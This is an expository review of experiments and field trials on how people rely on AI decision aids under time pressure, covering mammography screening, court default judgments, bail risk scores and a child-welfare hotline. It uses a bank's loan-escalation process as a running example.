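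A bank could improve feedback by mixing old applications with known outcomes into training sessions and telling officers the result after each decision. Officers would then learn from each decision within minutes instead of waiting years for the outcome of a live application. The bank could also vary the time allowed for each file to measure how much accuracy its officers lose when they hurry. The outcomes would come only from applicants who received loans, so the practice files would under-represent the kinds of applicants the bank used to refuse. More time would not help with files that even unhurried officers can't judge better than the software, unless the officers used it to obtain new evidence.

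## Experiments on judging a machine's advice against the clock

The doctors in those time-pressure experiments had to make a diagnosis by themselves. A loan officer reviewing an escalated file can often see the software's provisional answer, and can simply agree with it when in a hurry.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the figure an estimate starts from. People adjust away from that figure gradually, which takes effort and time. Suppose the software puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 30%, and the bank lends to anyone above 50%. A loan officer starts from 30% and adds five points for each reassuring document. Six documents would bring the estimate to 60%, and the applicant would get the loan. If time runs out after three, the estimate is 45% and the officer refuses, which is the same result as accepting the software's estimate, even though the officer never decided to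 trust it.

Overreliance can be severe even without a deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the size of the drop may differ with a real product. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for expertise in decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 76%.

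### How accuracy can hold steady while overreliance rises

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a deadline in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* by asking people to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, which was all the information people needed to solve the puzzle. The best medicine earned a full mark and a valid but inferior one earned half. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, always with a short reason.

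In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned orange, then red, but people could keep working after it ran out.

| Help from the AI | Average score, unhurried v hurried | Seconds per puzzle, unhurried v hurried | Overreliance, unhurried v hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% v 51% | 86 v 44 | – |
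| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77% v 74% | 76 v 41 | 41% v 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% v 76% | 79 v 55 | 36% v 44% |

(Overreliance here is how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.)

People who saw the advice with the puzzle accepted many more bad recommendations when hurried (p = 0.008), although, judging by scores alone, the deadline seemed to do almost no harm when people had advice.

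Both results can be true because most of the advice was good. The AI failed to recommend the best medicine on 40 puzzles in every 100, so an 18-point rise in overreliance means that people accepted about seven more bad recommendations in every 100 puzzles. Some of those lost them only half a mark, and some went to people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, since hurried people scored only 51% without help. On the other 60 puzzles, following the AI probably saved hurried people from many mistakes. The AI alone would have scored 70%, so relying on it more was a reasonable response to the timer.

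It is less reasonable on escalated cases, where the advice is wrong more often. Suppose a bank's officers accept wrong recommendations at the rates in this experiment, 41% unhurried and 59% hurried, and accept right ones at invented rates of 85% unhurried and 90% hurried. A loan decision has only two answers, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation is right.

| Share of the software's recommendations that are right | Officers' accuracy, unhurried | Officers' accuracy, hurried |
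|---|---|---|
| 94% (all applications) | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| 80% | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| 60% (escalated files) | 74.6% | 70.4% |
| 40% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Hurrying would make these officers more accurate on a random sample of applications but less accurate on the files they receive. The rates at which they accept the software's advice might change with its quality. They could learn to distrust software that was often wrong, or find its mistakes harder to spot on difficult files.

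An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues gave a weaker result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 56% in the timed blocks and 51% in the untimed ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). The likely reason is that people kept hurrying after the timer was removed. Those who began without a timer worked slowly at first, but after a timed block they worked almost as fast without the timer as with it. The untimed blocks were therefore a poor measure of unhurried work, so the main experiment assigned each person to only one condition. If the same effect can last for days, a bank's officers may still be rushing after a surge of applications has passed.

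### People keep the answer that came first

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) controlled the time for each decision more strictly. It showed 47 online workers facts about a student and an AI's prediction of whether the student would pass a course. In eight of the 36 cases, it reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about a tenth of the other predictions however long they had, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree with the AI.

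In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Those with longer to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it, which seems to contradict the previous experiment. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) notes that anchoring may explain both results. People short of time stayed with the answer that came first, which was the AI's in the previous experiment and their own in this one.

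Cao and colleagues found that the effect of the time before the first answer on reliance depended on the task. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a shorter look increased reliance. The 129 participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the decision of software that was right 92% of the time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look, compared with 14.8% after ten seconds. Their first answers were also less accurate after the shorter look (about 63% compared with 68%), so they disagreed with the software more often and had more occasions to switch.

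When the software was wrong, seeing its decision made people less accurate at every speed, but the drop was not significantly larger after the shorter look. Each participant saw only two such errors at each speed, too few to rule out a difference.

*Offloading Score* (2026) takes it as established that people rely more on AI under time pressure, and tests a new measure of reliance by checking whether people given one hour for a coding task score higher than people given four. That assumption is plausible for coders who can consult an AI from the start, but it would be unsafe to apply it to reviewers who have already given an answer and have only a few seconds to reconsider.

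The best recent evidence on professionals comes from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an estimate from working AI software. Half the images had a ten-second countdown.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
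| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance (0 = kept earlier estimate, 1 = adopted the AI's) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements replaced by the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those replacements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

As in the alien experiment, the deadline affected accuracy less when people had AI advice, and reliance on the AI increased. Under time pressure, the experts replaced correct judgements with wrong ones no more often, but the resulting errors were larger. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is suggestive at most. The replacement rate of about 7% can't be compared with the 59% among the alien doctors, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the replacements may be ordinary inconsistency between readings. Experts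 with more years of practice relied on the AI less.

### More time for the doubtful cases

An obvious way to use a reviewer's limited time is to give more of it to the cases where the AI is least confident. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 479 people and the same kind of student records. To give people an advantage, they withheld three useful facts from the AI, such as how many hours the student studied. One group had about 18 seconds for every case. Two groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these also saw a label showing whether that confidence was high or low. People without AI predictions had 25 seconds for every case.

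| Arrangement | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI prediction, equal time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, more time when unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI prediction, more time when unsure, with label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time had almost no effect unless people knew the reason for it. Even when they knew, they were 18 points less accurate on cases where the AI was unsure and wrong than people who had the same 25 seconds but saw no prediction. Seeing the prediction helped when it was right, so overall accuracy barely differed between the two groups. Fewer predictions would be right on escalated files, so less of the loss would be offset.

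The unexplained time limits also reduced agreement with the AI on cases where its confidence was high. People who had ten seconds and no label agreed with it on 84% of these cases, compared with 88% in the equal-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to distrust the AI because they had longer to look at its advice only when its confidence was low. Reviewers who see only escalated cases might come to distrust it too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label from that of the time, because no group had both the label and equal time.

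Time spent on a case is a poor measure of scrutiny. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated for longer when more depended on the decision, but they also tended to follow wrong advice more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), offering people money made them more likely to override an AI, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people who had no advice. When a file is escalated to an officer who can't judge it, the officer should ask for more documents or pass it to a colleague, and a confident-looking answer on the screen may discourage both.

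### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also hold the advice back. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

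When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. With the three delaying designs, that fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same pictures, so the delaying designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Over all the pictures, whether the advice was right or wrong, the delaying designs made no difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%). People also tended to dislike the designs that most reduced overreliance, which could be a problem in a job that uses them all day.

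Deciding before seeing the advice takes longer mainly when people are in a hurry. Participants without a countdown took 79 seconds per puzzle when they decided first, compared with 76 when the advice came with the puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues note that *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of X-ray reading, also found no difference in time between the two orders. With a countdown, participants took 55 seconds when they decided first and 41 when they saw the advice immediately. Hurried people save time by adopting the advice, which they can't do if they have to decide before seeing it.

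A busy team would find it hard to give up that time saving. The bank's five officers can properly review 1,200 files a week. If deciding first added a third to the time per file, as it did under the countdown, they could review only about 900 of the 1,000 that arrive. Among the alien doctors, deciding first lowered the rate of overreliance (44% instead of 59%) but raised accuracy by only two points, which could be chance. On that evidence, deciding first is worth the extra time only where the advice is wrong often enough, which is most likely among escalated files.

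Swaroop and colleagues also looked at whether some people benefit more than others. People who overrelied on the advice in the first half of a session mostly did so in the second. Under time pressure, they scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. The rest did about as well either way, and worked faster when they saw the advice at once. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, but a bank could test its officers for overreliance with little effort by giving them a few old files with known outcomes and wrong recommendations. It could then ask only the officers who accepted those recommendations to decide before seeing the advice.

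### Help that is quick to check

In July 2026, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues reported gains in both speed and accuracy in court work in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which it wins without a hearing. In Los Angeles, court lawyers have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it altogether.

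They then built a tool in which a language model extracts relevant passages and a program confirms that each one appears in the file. The model uses those passages to recommend whether the case meets each requirement, with links to the pages. In a controlled trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the tool. The tool raised their accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time by 26%, from roughly 49 seconds to 37.

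Students with the tool worked faster without letting more bad cases through. They rejected nine of 11 cases with fatal defects, compared with eight of 11 for students without it, and caught 17 of 18 excessive claims, compared with 11. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

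The largest gains came where a reviewer had to search many pages for a fact. For the date of the last payment, which determines whether the debt is too old to enforce, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% and the time fell by 34%. Finding that date in a long file is slow, but a reviewer who is shown the right page can confirm it quickly. Tracing who had owned the debt required more reasoning, and the 18% time saving was not statistically significant.

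The alien experiment also included reasons that were easy to check, and hurried people still relied too much on the AI. The results may differ because checking a reason does not always show whether the advice is good. If the tool quotes a payment date, a person can glance at the page to see whether it is right. If an AI recommends a valid but inferior medicine, checking its reason confirms only that the medicine is valid, and a person has to solve the whole puzzle to find the better one. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan is more like the puzzle. An officer could confirm from a quoted payslip what the applicant earned last month and still accept a bad recommendation to refuse the loan.

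Worledge and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from the quoted passages and how much from the recommendation, because no group saw the passages alone. They cite an earlier experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In *AI Knows Best?*, highlighting had no notable effect on overreliance. These results favour a screen that takes the officer straight to the payslips and the employer's number, and shows the provisional refusal only after the officer has recorded a view.

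None of these studies tested that combination under a deadline. The law students had ten minutes per case, more than twice what the court's lawyers have, and they worked from a checklist the court does not normally use. With four minutes, unaided reviewers would leave more pages unread, so the tool might help more, but reviewers might also stop opening the links. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

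## Field trials that measured outcomes

The law students who checked debt cases were in an experiment, so their mistakes harmed no debtors. A field trial tests an arrangement in a working clinic or court. Trained people decide about real patients or defendants, at the usual volume and often for months, and researchers count the harm, such as cancers that a screening programme missed. If chance determines which cases go through the arrangement, a difference in harm is good evidence that the arrangement caused it.

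Field trials that measure outcomes are rare. The largest come from breast cancer screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and struggle to find enough radiologists.

### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial in Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read them, under rules given in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies.

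| AI score | Radiologists | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Hidden |
| 8–9 | One | Shown |
| 10 | Two | Shown |

If a tenth of women score 10 and get two readings while the rest get one, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the actual cut in reading workload was 44%.

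The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that came to light between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, calls this rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

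| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Not worse, but not proved better

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, a test of whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The researchers decided that AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the rate with two radiologists.

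The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. But the interval includes 1, so the result doesn't prove a reduction. The data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Allegretto's news report says that AI-supported mammography "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%", but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, correctly describes the 12% as non-significant.

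Interval cancers are rare, so even this large trial had few of them, roughly 82 in one group and 93 in the other if the groups were equal in size. Chance could easily produce that gap. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about eleven times as many women, more than a million, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group's interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, its sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Adding the first two rows of the table gives 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the difference is probably cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never.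 Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women didn't need. The expert panel favours the first interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next screening round, which should help settle the question.

### High risk and uncertainty

MASAI tested something narrower than escalation, because a radiologist read every image and the software never decided a case alone. For about nine in ten women, the main change was that one radiologist read the images instead of two. The result therefore supports removing the second reader for images with low scores, but it can't show what would happen if nobody read them.

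The software also selected cases for a second reader by their risk of cancer, not by how uncertain its prediction was. The two can differ greatly when the software rates cancer as almost certain. A system that escalated only uncertain cases would not escalate those images, but in MASAI they went to two radiologists. For most images the difference is smaller, because cancer is rare. Even if every cancer in the AI group had been among the tenth of women with the highest scores, only about 8% of those women would have had one. "No cancer" would still be the more likely answer for most of them, but it would be less certain than for women with lower scores.

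The AI also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more, so the extra cancers may have been found more because of the marks than because of how the trial divided the work. Lång's team is now running the same software on the other group's images to see whether AI support mainly prevented missed cancers in high-scoring images or false alarms in low-scoring ones.

### Alerts that ask people to look again

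Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Software from the company Vara tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without help. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

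The software showed 2,233 of these alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group.

Radiologists could also disagree with the "normal" tags. In the AI group, 8,032 tagged examinations went to a conference of radiologists, who recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three for the safety net. Reviewing examinations that the software was confident were normal seems to have added little, although the researchers don't yet know how many interval cancers the tagged group will have.

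The comparison between women screened with and without AI is weaker than MASAI's, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used the AI viewer to read images tagged normal, then went back to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. Healthy women were therefore over-represented in the AI group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. After the researchers reweighted the data to compare similar readers and similar tags, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The reweighting more than doubled the gap, so the size of the benefit depends on whether that adjustment was right. The researchers checked it in several ways, including a test with a pretend intervention, which showed almost no effect, as it should.

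More than half of the adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, which is abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI as a check after the human decision was complete. Their study, called GEMINI, covered 10,889 women in one region of Scotland. Two readers judged each woman's images without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third decided if they disagreed. When the final decision was not to recall but the AI would have recalled, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious areas outlined.

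| | German safety net | GEMINI extra review |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked again | The radiologist who had just cleared the images | Two or three senior readers |
| Cases people reviewed | 2,233 (0.9% of women) | 1,345 (12.4% of women) |
| Recalls | 541 (24% of reviews) | 55 (4% of reviews) |
| Cancers | 204 (9% of reviews) | 11 (0.8% of reviews) |

The Scottish panel reviewed a much longer list of mostly false alarms and dismissed 96% of them. One reason is that the AI flagged far more images. Another is that at least two people had already cleared every woman on the list, whereas a German alert came after one radiologist's reading. The panel still raised the number of cancers found by about a tenth. Four of the 11 additional cancers were in women whose images a third reader had already examined.

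More than half of the dismissals came after the panel compared the images with the woman's earlier mammograms and found no notable change. The AI had not used those earlier mammograms.

The panel spent under 30 seconds on 63% of reviews and under a minute on 90%. A case that goes to a third reader at the same centre usually takes one or two minutes. Using the midpoint of each time band gives a total of about 12 hours for the panel, or roughly one hour per extra cancer, which amounts to two or three hours of staff time. Longer reviews more often ended in a recall, probably because the panel, like the doctors with written cases, spent longer on the harder ones.

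In both studies, a person decides first and the software then picks out decisions for people to reconsider, the reverse of escalation. This avoids the anchoring seen in the laboratory, but it takes more human work than escalation because a person still does every first reading.

### Simulations of true escalation

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, describe a design they call decision referral, which is much closer to the bank's. The software clears images that score below a lower threshold, marks those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and sends the rest to a radiologist, who doesn't see the software's assessment.

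They tested this on past German examinations, using the radiologist's original answer for images between the thresholds and the software's answer for the rest. The software alone was worse than a single radiologist at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women, but the combination was better than either. The software's confident answers were more accurate than the radiologists' on the same images, and the radiologists handled the images where the software was weak. The software correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a person.

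*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to defer to a clinician. For each past case, it needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the truth, such as a biopsy result. It uses these to estimate how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at each score, then applies the learning-to-defer rule. Clinicians tend to be more accurate than the AI when its score is in the middle range.

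Estimating that band is hard because so few screened women have cancer. CoDoC's training set for British mammograms had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds can look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases can't move the boundary. The researchers then tested it on 25,856 other women.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
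|---|---|---|
| *Leibig and colleagues* | | |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| *Dvijotham and colleagues* | | |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to those readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The sensitivities in the two halves of the table are not comparable, because Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found, while Dvijotham and colleagues also counted those that appeared within 39 months. CoDoC's gain in specificity was statistically significant, but its gain in sensitivity was not. It also cut the clinicians' work by about two-thirds.

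In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

None of this happened in a clinic. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe their work as "purely theoretical". Both simulations assume that radiologists who received only the doubtful images would judge them as they did when those images were mixed in with thousands of easy ones. The galaxy experiment gives some reason to doubt that. Leibig and colleagues say that cancer was about as common among the referred images as among all images, so a change in how often radiologists see cancer would not affect their judgment, though fatigue still could.

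The simulation of decision referral and the German field study were both based on Vara's software. In the clinics, the software tagged images as "normal" instead of clearing them automatically, and radiologists still read them. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the tagged images, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15% instead of 2.5%.

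| Study | What happened to patients | What the researchers simulated |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two radiologists read each image, depending on its score | Nothing |
| German study | Radiologists read every image, with tags and alerts if they chose | Leaving "normal" images unread |
| GEMINI | Senior readers reviewed 1,345 extra cases | AI replacing some second readings |
| Decision referral | Nothing | The whole design |
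| CoDoC | Nothing | The whole design |

### Where the work goes

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations and grouped them by how each used the AI. A ratio of 1 in the table means no change from conventional reading.

| Use of the AI | Ratio of cancers found | Ratio of recalls | First and second readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, which decides how many people read an image | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | Down 19% to 70% |
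| Replacing one of two readers | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Mostly halved |
| Marks on the image, with people reading as before | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change |

Triage, the group that includes both MASAI and decision referral, had the best results. But the detection rate held steady partly because researchers chose thresholds that would keep it steady. Only two of the 13 studies were prospective trials that could show cause and effect, and all three studies of decision referral were simulations.

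Replacing one of two radiologists with AI can shift work to arbitration instead of removing it, because AI disagrees with radiologists more often than they disagree with each other. In one Australian simulation, arbitrations rose by 305%, from about 5% of examinations to about 20%. For every 1,000 women screened, the programme would avoid 1,000 ordinary readings and add 150 arbitrations. That is worthwhile if any radiologist can arbitrate, but if only two senior radiologists can, their arbitration workload quadruples. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI all read the same images during real screening. Using only the AI and one of the radiologists would have reduced arbitrations by 21%, so whether arbitrations increase depends on the threshold and on how the software and the readers differ.

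More seriously, if the AI in a simulation flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared years ago, the records often can't show whether she had cancer, because nobody gave her a biopsy at the time. GEMINI could count its 11 extra cancers only because doctors called the women back.

### Judges and a risk score

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The problem is worse in the courts. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether the police arrest that person again, but when the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it.

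*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge holds a short first hearing after an arrest and either releases the person on a promise to return or sets cash bail. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the chance that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. Their results are interim because they analysed only 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

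Random assignment solves much of the problem, as some invented figures for 1,000 defendants in each group show.

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, not rearrested | 550 | 540 |
| Released, rearrested | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail, so outcome of release unknown | 300 | 320 |

Random assignment should give each group about the same number of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released. With the recommendation, the judge released ten fewer of these defendants, and must therefore have needlessly set cash bail for ten more. The judge also released ten fewer people who went on to be rearrested, so the total number of mistakes didn't change. This method measures the difference between the groups in how often the judge set bail needlessly, but not the number of such cases in either group. It requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through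 the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

In the real data, showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, measured by new arrests. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in roughly a quarter when the judge had, a drop of about 5.6 percentage points.

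The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers calculated limits on how well it could have done. The outcome is known when the tool recommended cash bail for someone the judge released, but not when it recommended release for someone who got cash bail, so the researchers considered the best and worst cases for the second kind of disagreement. The tool was usually harsher than the judge, so most disagreements were of the first kind and the limits were narrow enough to be useful.

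Used alone, the tool would have set cash bail for substantially more people who would not have been rearrested, without clearly reducing the number released and then rearrested. The judge was clearly better overall if one needless demand for cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one rearrest after release. If needless bail is given less weight than that, the results were inconclusive, and they did not favour the tool at any weight. Llama3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

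They also searched for the best rule for when to show the judge the recommendation. Under the rule they found, the judge would see it only in the rare cases where the scores for missing court and for new crime are fairly high and the tool also warns of violence. Even this rule would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

The judge in this trial decided every case, so the trial tested advice, not escalation. It does show that a person can outperform a tool and gain no accuracy from consulting it.

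### Why screening and bail gave different results

The screening software uses the same images as the radiologist to detect cancer that is already present, and a biopsy can confirm the finding within weeks. The bail tool uses a few facts about a person's past to predict a future event that depends partly on whether the police make an arrest. The judge also knows those facts and can learn more at the hearing, so the tool's recommendation adds little.

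Radiologists also get much better practice than judges. They read hundreds of images a week, find out what happened to the women they recalled, and in Britain review interval cancers to see what they missed. Screening comes close to the conditions that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires. Judges are trained in law and get no feedback on whether the people they detained could safely have been released without bail.

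Time also matters. A first reading at the Scottish centre takes 30 to 60 seconds, and almost every image is normal. A reader working at that speed will sometimes miss a visible cancer, and software, which doesn't tire, can flag it. At a bail hearing, though, weighing the information is harder than noticing it.

The bank's problem looks more like bail, because repayment lies in the future and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But the bank could copy the Wisconsin method to test escalation itself. It could take 1,000 files scored below 80% and randomly assign half to the software and half to officers. Suppose the software approves 215 of its 500 applicants, of whom 145 repay and 70 default, while the officers approve 280 of theirs, of whom 215 repay and 65 default. The officers have made five fewer wrong approvals and, by the same reasoning as in the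 bail trial, 70 fewer wrong refusals, which makes them 15 percentage points more accurate than the software on these files. The bank would have to wait until the loans were repaid or defaulted, but it would not have to lend to anyone whom both the software and the officers would refuse.

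## Records from working systems: overrides, alerts and time per case

Few organisations assign cases at random to a person or a machine, but many keep records of what their staff decided. A bank, for example, can look up every file on which an officer overruled the software.

The simplest check is to compare those overrides with their outcomes. If officers approved 100 applicants the software would have refused, and 70 of them repaid, those overrides were mostly right. Because of the selective-labels problem, the bank can't run the same check on applicants the officers refused against the software's advice.

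Researchers therefore look for situations that happen to resemble an experiment. A software fault may show staff the wrong score, a rota may assign similar cases to different judges, or a promotion may cut the time someone has for the same work.

### Call workers and a faulty score

The most favourable record comes from a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a social worker should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records, such as past welfare cases and criminal history, to score the risk in each call from 1 to 20. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from home reaches 18, the screen marks an investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without one.

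The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real values, so the tool had scored some families as if parts of their history didn't exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used records of 11,802 calls to compare the score shown on the screen with the one the tool should have given.

Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of underscored calls led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% for the other calls in that band.

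Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Of all the calls marked "mandatory", they sent 66% for investigation, compared with 57% of those the fault had wrongly put in that category. Below the highest scores, they treated overestimated calls much like correctly scored ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success mainly to their access to other information. They had heard the call and could open the administrative records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. Workers hired later might not know how to do this. The tool displayed no explanation or list of inputs. Either could have exposed the fault, but could also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

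This fault was probably easier to notice than most, because a worker who saw a low score beside a long history of welfare cases had an obvious reason to doubt the score. When a model has the right data and still makes a bad prediction, there is no such mismatch.

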